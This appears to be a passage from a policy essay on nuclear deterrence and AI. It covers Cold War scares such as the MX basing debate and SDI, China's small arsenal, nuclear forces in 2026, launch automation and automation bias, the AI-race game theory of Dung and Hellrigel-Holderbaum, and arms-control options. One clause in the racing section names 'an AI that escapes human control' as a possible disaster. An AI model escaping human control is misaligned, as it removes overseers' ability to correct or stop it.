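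The United States planned to respond with the MX, an accurate missile with ten warheads. President Carter wanted to move 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. Aiming two warheads at every shelter would have taken 9,200 warheads, about 50 percent more than the Soviet Union had in its whole strategic force in 1980. The plan was very expensive and unpopular with local residents. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned on closing the "window of vulnerability", cancelled the shelter plan in 1981, then asked a commission under the retired general Brent Scowcroft what to do instead.

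In April 1983, the Scowcroft Commission accepted that Minuteman silos were becoming vulnerable, because it was still using the old accuracy figures. But it pointed out that the United States also had bombers and submarines so that it would not depend on silos. CIA analysts had made the same point ten years earlier. The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos and developing a small missile with a single warhead, which would make a less tempting target. Congress paid for 50 MX missiles. These were among the country's most valuable missiles, and they went into the silos that had supposedly become unsafe. The small missile never entered service.

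Soviet leaders don't seem to have thought they had an opportunity to strike first. In 1981, while Americans were debating the risk of a Soviet first strike, Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented worldwide watch for an American one. Its officers abroad looked for signs such as lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues reported alarming details they didn't believe because Moscow had asked for them. The alarm peaked in late 1983. Soviet leaders misjudged American intentions, although they were right that their forces had weaknesses.

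### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Two weeks before Scowcroft's commission reported, Reagan announced a research programme that he hoped would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". It was called the Strategic Defense Initiative, though critics nicknamed it Star Wars. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov called it an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. Even an imperfect defence could have done that if an American first strike had left few Soviet missiles to intercept.

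The United States spent around $30 billion on the programme over ten years and never deployed the shield, but the Soviet Union couldn't have known in 1983 that this would be the outcome. In 1985 its weapons designers won approval for large missile defence and space weapon programmes of their own, many of which they had wanted before Reagan's speech. In May 1987 they launched an 80-tonne test version of a laser battle station, which fell into the Pacific because it turned the wrong way before firing its engines.

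Soviet scientists had meanwhile told their leaders that defeating an American shield would be much cheaper than copying it. They suggested decoys, missiles with faster-burning engines, and weapons that could attack satellites. The physicist Pavel Podvig, using documents from a Soviet official's archive, concludes in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that the Soviet Union soon chose this course and avoided a race it would have lost. Some of the missile work continued in Russia after 1991.

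Podvig thinks Reagan's missile-defence programme mostly got in the way of arms control, whereas its admirers say that it frightened the Soviet Union into making concessions, or bankrupted the country. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all their ballistic missiles, and perhaps all nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev insisted on confining the programme to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Four months later Gorbachev stopped making limits on the programme a condition for removing medium-range missiles from Europe, and the two countries signed a treaty in December 1987. The programme's supporters can argue that Gorbachev would not have been so eager to negotiate without it, but he also had strong economic reasons to negotiate, and the treaty came only after he had decided that the programme was less of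 a threat.

### China's small arsenal

China faced greater danger than either superpower for most of this period but built a far smaller nuclear force. It tested its first bomb in 1964 but had no missile that could reach all of the continental United States until 1981. It had only a couple of these missiles then, and about 20 by the end of the century. It built one ballistic missile submarine in the 1980s, which never went on a nuclear patrol.

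China's restraint left it exposed to Soviet pressure. After the two countries fought on their border in 1969, Soviet nuclear threats pushed China into resuming border talks. China's leaders left Beijing in case of a surprise attack, and cities across the country dug shelters. China's few nuclear weapons also did not stop the Soviet Union from building up its conventional forces nearby. According to Garthoff, the Soviet army near China grew from 15 divisions to more than 50 over the next decade or so.

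But China did not give up its territory or its form of government, and it made up for some of its weakness by improving its relations with the United States, beginning with Nixon's visit in 1972. This gave the Soviet Union another reason not to attack. When China invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally, in 1979, the Soviet Union stayed out of the fighting.

In its first two decades as a nuclear power, China was poor and short of engineers, and the Cultural Revolution disrupted much of its research, so it might have built more weapons if it could. The period from about 1990 to 2015 is better evidence that a state can stay calm under threat. China's economy grew enormously and American missiles and sensors improved, yet by 2016 China had only about 45 long-range missiles that could reach American cities. During those years it spent money on trucks, tunnels and solid-fuelled missiles, which made its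 force harder to destroy without making it much larger.

### Where AI is different

In the American scares, politicians and contractors at home gained more than either the United States or the Soviet Union did abroad. New weapons also tended to arrive after the evidence for them had been discredited, because correcting an estimate took less time than cancelling a programme. Garthoff notes that American analysts hardly ever considered that Soviet leaders might be reacting to what the United States was building, or that the analysts' own estimates might help produce the threat they were measuring.

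AI could make such mistakes harder to correct in time. The American scares lasted for years:

| Scare | Alarm began | Analysts largely corrected it | What changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap | 1955 | 1958 | Factory numbers and U-2 photographs |
| Missile gap | 1957 | 1961 | Satellite photographs and a spy |
| Window of vulnerability | about 1978 | 1984–85 | A second look at Soviet missile tests |

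AI companies now release new models every few months, so a government that took four years to correct a mistake about a rival's AI would be several generations of models too late. Its orders for new submarines would still rest on long-range forecasts. In 1964 American analysts had satellite photographs of every Soviet silo field, yet their forecast of the Soviet missile force six years ahead was wrong by a factor of two or three. Forecasting what AI will be able to do against submarines in 2040 is much harder. AI may help analysts notice their errors sooner, but only if evidence of those errors exists.

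AI may have no equivalent of the satellite photographs that ended the missile gap. A large missile force needs railways, concrete and thousands of workers, and a satellite that photographs enough of a country will see them. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the software running inside it. However many photographs an analyst collects, the chance of detecting secret software stays close to zero, so finding nothing is almost no evidence that nothing is there. Team B was wrong to treat missing evidence of a Soviet submarine detector as a bad sign, but its critics would have been just as wrong to find missing evidence reassuring if the threat had been secret software.

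Private development makes AI easier to observe in some ways. Anyone can pay to use a company's public models and test them, whereas Soviet analysts had no such access to Minuteman missiles. But companies may keep their best models internal for months, and they have commercial reasons to advertise what their systems can do. A company that exaggerates to impress investors may frighten Beijing without meaning to, unlike Khrushchev, who exaggerated in order to frighten Washington. Even the company's own government may not know how much of what it says is true.

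In the 1950s, missile contractors could lobby for an ICBM force but could not build one without a government order. AI companies train their most capable models mainly to sell them, and start the next one without waiting for a military order. A president who wanted to reassure a rival, as Nixon did by giving up most missile defences in 1972, would first have to get several competing companies to stop training new models.

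## Is AI driving a nuclear build-up now, and what could restrain it?

The nuclear powers are expanding and modernising their arsenals, but there is little public evidence that AI is a main cause. Most of the new weapons programmes began before the current AI boom, and governments justify them by citing missile defences, one another's weapons or war. AI is more likely to prolong the build-up and to make the new forces more dangerous to operate.

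### The arsenals in 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes a standard yearly count of nuclear weapons, *World nuclear forces*. In it, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear powers had 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier.

| January 2026 | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
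| Change in the estimate over the year | 0 | +91 | +20 |
| Warheads deployed with operational forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |

Russia accounts for 91 of the extra 130 warheads, mainly because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate of its shorter-range weapons. China, India and North Korea account for the other 40. The real growth in warheads during 2025 was therefore small.

The bigger changes are in launchers. China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, though there is no public evidence that any of them carry nuclear warheads. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) considers the possibility that China will pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. China would have to add about 95 a year to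 do so, nearly five times as many as SIPRI thinks it added in 2025.

The United States could expand its deployed force without making new warheads. Each of its land-based missiles carries one warhead, though some could carry three, and only about half of its submarine warheads are at sea. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, loading the rest would put about 1,325 more warheads on missiles, more than twice China's stockpile. Russia has about 810 long-range warheads in storage.

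The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. Russia had stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023. No treaty now caps the nuclear forces of the United States, Russia or China. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had promised a "new era" of arms control but had not engaged constructively with Moscow or Beijing.

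The end of data sharing already makes simple questions hard to answer, such as whether Russia kept to the treaty's warhead limit. Kristensen and Korda estimated that Russia had about 1,596 warheads on its long-range missiles a month before the treaty expired, which would be slightly over the limit. The excess could easily be an error in the estimate, and outsiders have no official figures to check it against.

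All three countries are also developing new ways to deliver warheads:

| Country | New systems | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Sentinel land-based missile, Columbia-class submarine, B-21 bomber, nuclear cruise missile for the navy | Sentinel is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost; the first Columbia is 17 months late |
| Russia | Sarmat heavy missile, Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile, Poseidon torpedo, Oreshnik intermediate-range missile | Sarmat is more than eight years late and has failed most of its tests; Russia says Burevestnik flew 14,000 km in October 2025 |
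| China | DF-61 land-based missile, JL-1 missile for bombers, a new class of submarine | China showed both missiles at a parade in September 2025; the submarine seems to be delayed |

Because Sentinel is late, the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, will have to serve until at least 2050 and may therefore face whatever AI can do in the 2040s.

### What is causing the growth?

The build-up began before the current AI boom, so AI probably wasn't its original cause. In 2015, the US Air Force chose a company to build the B-21 bomber. Vladimir Putin unveiled Sarmat, Burevestnik and Poseidon in March 2018, and outside analysts found China's silo fields in satellite photographs in 2021. ChatGPT, which set off the boom, came out in November 2022. AI may still have contributed, because participants in RAND workshops were already discussing in 2017 how it could track mobile launchers, and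 Chinese planners may have been worrying about the same thing.

Missile defence is the best explanation for Russia's most unusual weapons, such as its nuclear-powered cruise missile and ocean-crossing torpedo. Putin presented them as an answer to America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and they have little obvious use except to get around missile defences. Russia began these programmes before President Trump ordered Golden Dome in 2025, but Golden Dome gives Russia and China a reason to continue such programmes.

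Russia and China have both objected to Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system. In May 2025, Putin and Xi Jinping issued a joint statement that called the project "deeply destabilising" and complained that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to abandon it, warning of an arms race in space. The Kremlin's spokesman called it a sovereign matter for the United States but said it would make talks on strategic stability necessary. That September, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, and warned that putting interceptors in space could undo the arrangement.

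These statements show what the two governments want from the United States, but not how well they expect the shield to work. Russia and China would gain from stopping even a shield they thought they could defeat, because defeating it would cost money. They are also working on their own missile defences.

Conventional attacks in 2025 gave nuclear states another reason to want forces that are harder to find, whatever AI might do later. In May, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Russia spread its bombers to three additional bases during the year, and Ukraine attacked all three with drones in June.

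War and doubts about alliances explain much of the nuclear build-up in Europe. Kristensen and Korda think the mixed performance of Russia's conventional weapons in Ukraine could deepen its reliance on nuclear ones. Britain plans to buy 12 aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, and in March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads. European governments were responding to Russia and to their doubts about Trump's commitment to NATO.

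Prestige is harder to test as a motive. China showed off its new missiles at a military parade, but a parade can both impress citizens and warn an enemy.

Kristensen and Korda suggest that the most important cause of the build-up may be that every nuclear state wants to keep a secure second strike as its adversaries' weapons and defences improve. AI could be one of those improvements, but they don't list it. They say AI will probably do mostly support work in nuclear command, such as predicting when equipment will need repair.

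Officials writing about AI and nuclear weapons mostly discuss who decides to launch. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Pentagon promised to keep a "human in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control such decisions. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon treats adopting AI as a race, but the strategy covers the armed forces as a whole. Officials don't argue in any of these texts that a rival's AI requires more warheads.

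Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that the pursuit of military AI is speeding up modernisation and worsening the security dilemma, because each side fears falling behind. The article is conceptual and makes no claim about how Russia has used AI in nuclear decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, warns that AI may erode some countries' ability to retaliate and push them to use their weapons before they lose them. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source identifies a government that ordered a missile because of AI.

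A government that thought AI could find its launchers would have good reason not to announce it, so official silence isn't strong evidence against AI as a cause of the build-up. What governments buy next will be better evidence.

### How protective measures can cause accidents

A state that fears a disarming strike can prepare to launch faster, let more people order a launch, move its weapons around and reveal less about them. Each of these measures can help it retaliate but can also raise the risk of starting a war by mistake.

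China is learning to launch its nuclear missiles faster. For decades it stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so a confused crew could not have fired a nuclear weapon. Kristensen and Korda now estimate that about 34 warheads may be with operational forces, though they are quite unsure. According to the Pentagon, China's warning satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large radars can then check the alarm in time for China to fire before the attack lands.

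Delegating launch authority protects a state whose leaders might die in the first minutes of an attack, but it raises the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose each person with that authority has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly ordering a launch during a crisis. Having fifty such people instead of one, each able to act alone, would raise the total risk from 0.01 percent to about 0.5 percent.

Keeping weapons on the move wears out people and machines. British missile submarine patrols lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s, but recent ones have reportedly lasted 150 to 200 days because maintenance delays left few submarines available. Kristensen and Korda say this may have contributed to operating errors and accidents. Movement can also frighten the other side, which may not be able to tell whether launchers are leaving a garrison for safety or to attack.

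Secrecy makes such misreadings more likely. Britain has stopped publishing the size of its stockpile, and France announced in 2026 that it would do the same. Under New START, the United States and Russia had notified each other about changes to their forces. A government that hides its forces to make them harder to target also withholds information that might reassure its rival.

### The false alarm of 1983

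On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars also hadn't detected anything, so he correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

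Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because Petrov had no authority to launch and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But they would have had only minutes to decide, three weeks after a Soviet pilot shot down a Korean airliner, while Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of an American first strike.

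Some simple arithmetic shows why the political atmosphere mattered so much. Suppose that the satellites never miss a real attack but give a false alarm one night in a thousand, and that radars independently do the same. The chance that an alarm is real then depends heavily on how likely an attack was in the first place:

| Chance of a real attack that night | Chance it is real if only the satellites have reported | Chance it is real if both systems report an attack |
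|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (a quiet night) | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 (a severe crisis) | 50% | 99.9% |

The satellites are equally reliable on both nights, but the same false alarm is far more convincing during a crisis. A government that thinks a rival's AI has exposed its own weapons may therefore be more likely to believe a false alarm, even if its warning system uses no AI.

Putting AI in that system would add other risks. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the software on simulations. If they hadn't thought of sunlight on clouds, the simulations would probably leave it out.

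A human watching the software may not catch the mistake. Horowitz describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a monitoring task and gave some of them an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better than those with it, who missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Because of it, a future Petrov could be on duty and still not provide the independent judgement the job requires.

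AI could also make mistakes less likely. If software recognises a launch sooner or checks more sensors, a president has more time to think. But the benefit disappears if the armed forces use the extra minutes to prepare a faster launch. One speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that slowness is useful because it gives diplomats time to calm a crisis.

### Why insecure states may take more risks with AI

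Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to use AI dangerously depends largely on how confident it is in its second strike. Suppose one state thinks it has a 95 percent chance of being able to retaliate after an attack, another thinks it has a 30 percent chance, and an automated launch system would raise both to 99 percent. Both states would take on the same risk of an accidental war, but the less confident state is much more likely to accept it because it would gain 69 percentage points, while the other would gain only 4.

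This gives a country that leads in AI a reason to want its rivals to feel safe. If they believe it can find their missiles, they may automate their launch procedures. American planners would then face more nervous and less predictable opponents, whether or not the United States could find the missiles.

There is only a little evidence for the theory so far. The US Air Force decided not to build an uncrewed nuclear version of the B-21. Russia is developing the uncrewed Poseidon, and Russian sources have talked about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted by automation than countries with safer forces.

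Russia is an awkward example of a state turning to automation because it doubts its second strike, since it has the world's largest nuclear stockpile and could retaliate in many ways. Horowitz offers a different and reasonable explanation, that Russia's weaker conventional forces might make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also suggests that autocrats may like automation because they don't trust their own officers. There are too few cases to tell which of these causes matters most.

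The danger also changes as people gain experience. Horowitz says people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about the right amount. He thinks the early period is the most dangerous. But too little trust can do harm too if officers ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm.

### Threatening to let a machine decide

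Automation might also help a state make nuclear threats that would otherwise be too suicidal to believe. A leader who handed the decision to a computer could claim to have no choice any more.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Everyone read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some, chosen at random, read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention. The others read that humans would decide whether to launch, as they normally would. The researchers then asked whether the threat was credible and whether Britain should back down.

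Automating the threat made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry it out. It made members of parliament 9 points more likely to support backing down, even though they didn't find the automated threat more believable on average. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about what would happen, and that a computer can't be persuaded to change course.

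The result for the public is fairly solid, but the result for politicians is weaker because there were only about 100 of them, or 50 per group if split evenly. A simple comparison of groups that small has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so a 9-point difference could be due to chance. All participants also knew from the scenario that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its opponents of that, and they would suspect it had kept a way to switch the system off.

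This kind of threat doesn't require a lead in AI. A simple computer connected to a few sensors would be enough, so a state far behind could make the threat against the leader. It would be a reckless way to make up for weakness, but a government losing a war might consider it.

### Is it worth racing to lead in AI?

Winning the AI race is worth less if a rival with nuclear weapons can still refuse the winner's demands. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point as part of their case in *Against racing to AGI*, even though they grant for much of the argument that AGI is coming soon and would be enormously powerful.

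They begin with the game that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. Two states each choose whether to race, and the numbers rank the outcomes for one of them:

| What the state does | Rival holds back: before → after revision | Rival races: before → after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |
| Holds back | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 |

With the original numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by not racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of both states racing from 2 to 1, because haste leaves less time to prevent disasters such as an AI that escapes human control or a war started to stop a rival's project. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance, and rivals can steal or sabotage the leader's models.

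They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still weakly dominant. Racing is better than holding back if the rival races, and equally good if the rival holds back. A state that can't influence its rival should therefore race if there is any chance that the rival will.

Their argument needs a further claim, which they do make, that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Treating the rankings as real quantities shows how much influence is necessary. If racing makes the rival race with probability a, and holding back makes it race with probability b, holding back is better when

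3 − 3b > 3 − 2a, or b < 2a/3.

If the rival is 90 percent likely to race when a state races, restraint makes sense for that state only if it lowers the likelihood to below 60 percent. Restraint could have that effect between two governments with good inspections, but this is harder to believe when each suspects the other of running a secret project.

Nuclear deterrence helps their case more directly by protecting the loser. They leave the value of holding back while the rival races at 0, since the winner can then do as it likes. If the loser's nuclear weapons preserve its independence, that outcome might be worth 2. Holding back would then be better even against a rival that is certain to race, because a safe loss would be worth more than a dangerous race.

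A government might reasonably reply that 2 is too generous. The loser could still lose allies, markets and small wars, and it would share the danger if the winner lost control of its AI. It also needs good AI of its own to find out whether its submarines have become easy to detect. A state that relies on deterrence may therefore have to stay fairly close to the leader, even if it has no wish to rule anyone.

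But that is a reason to keep up, not to get as far ahead as possible. Two states that only want to keep up could accept the same limits if each could check on the other, whereas two states can't both be far ahead. A country without nuclear weapons or a reliable protector is in a worse position, because it can't count on being safe if it falls behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no full AI race had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between companies and countries. By September 2026, Kimball was describing companies and governments as already caught up in a high-stakes competition. Some of that competition is commercial and would continue even if military leaders agreed that military dominance was impossible.

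### Keeping humans in charge of launches

The easiest restraint to agree on is a promise that only humans will decide to use nuclear weapons, which the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. Leaders have a selfish reason to accept it, since few want to give a machine their most important power. But a leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war may want to do so, and Horowitz warns that the states least sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack would be the least willing to sign.

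Nobody can fully verify a promise not to automate nuclear launches, because inspectors would need to see the launch software, and no state will show that to its enemies. Schwartz and Horowitz still favour a binding treaty, backed by each country's own laws, because breaking a public commitment is politically damaging. The treaty would work best against states that want to use an automatic launch system to threaten others. A state could secretly install one as insurance, but using it for blackmail would mean revealing the violation.

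Kimball notes that states have not agreed on what "human in the loop" means. For example, a president with four minutes to choose from options written by software is technically in control. Kimball therefore proposes that states also give up plans for prompt retaliation and put "firebreaks" in command systems to block automated steps towards nuclear use. Giving up prompt launch would do more to protect human judgement than requiring a person to sign every order. But a state whose missiles are all in silos would fear losing them in an attack, so it would probably have to move some of its weapons to safer places first.

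### Notification and dialogue

A promise to warn a rival before a missile test is much easier to check, because satellites can see the launch. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile tests. Such warnings take little effort and make it less likely that someone will mistake a test for an attack.

Horowitz suggests an agreement on accidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet ships operating near each other. If a drone strayed into another country's waters, its owner would have an agreed way to explain. The other country might not believe the explanation, since nobody can tell from outside whether a drone acted autonomously or followed an order. Leaders could still accept the agreement because it would leave their forces intact and might prevent an unwanted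 war. They would be more reluctant to share methods for making AI safer, because those methods could also make a rival's weapons more reliable and therefore more effective.

### Limits on warheads, interceptors and sensors

The United States and Russia know how to verify limits on warheads, and both have reasons to want such limits. Their modernisation programmes are late and expensive, and each could quickly load more warheads from storage if the other did. China has less reason to join. A freeze would keep its arsenal smaller than theirs, and a higher common ceiling would require inspections that could show which of its silos are empty. Uncertainty about which silos hold missiles helps to protect them. Inspectors could avoid the problem by counting every silo as full, but then China would have to accept a count that overstated its force.

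Limits on interceptors in orbit would also be fairly easy to verify, because other countries can track satellites and count them. An American president might agree to a shield that is large enough to stop a few North Korean missiles but too small to threaten Russia or China. If a larger shield wouldn't stop Russian or Chinese missiles, the United States would give up little and could ask for limits on their warheads in return. Russia and China would want this deal most if AI seemed likely to make the larger shield work, but a president who expected that would refuse, much as the United States refused to limit multiple warheads in 1972, when it was ahead.

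Sensors are much harder to limit. The same radar satellite can map a flood, monitor a treaty or look for a missile launcher, and inspectors can't see what software an intelligence agency uses to analyze the images. During the Cold War, some analysts proposed sanctuaries where neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines. Such a deal would be partly verifiable, because the submarines' owner might detect an intruder. But the US Navy would have to give up a threat that forces rivals to keep ships at home on guard, and it would probably want a lot in return.

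### What governments say about AI

Even without a treaty, governments could also be more careful about what they claim AI can do. If a general boasts that AI will soon be able to find submarines anywhere in the ocean, planners in Moscow and Beijing may believe it and order more submarines and missiles.

A leader may like the boast because it attracts money at home and might frighten a rival into concessions. But a leader who took Horowitz's argument seriously would see that it also makes the rival less confident in its own forces and more trusting of its warning computers. Denials are less useful, because a state that can find its rival's submarines has good reason to say it can't.
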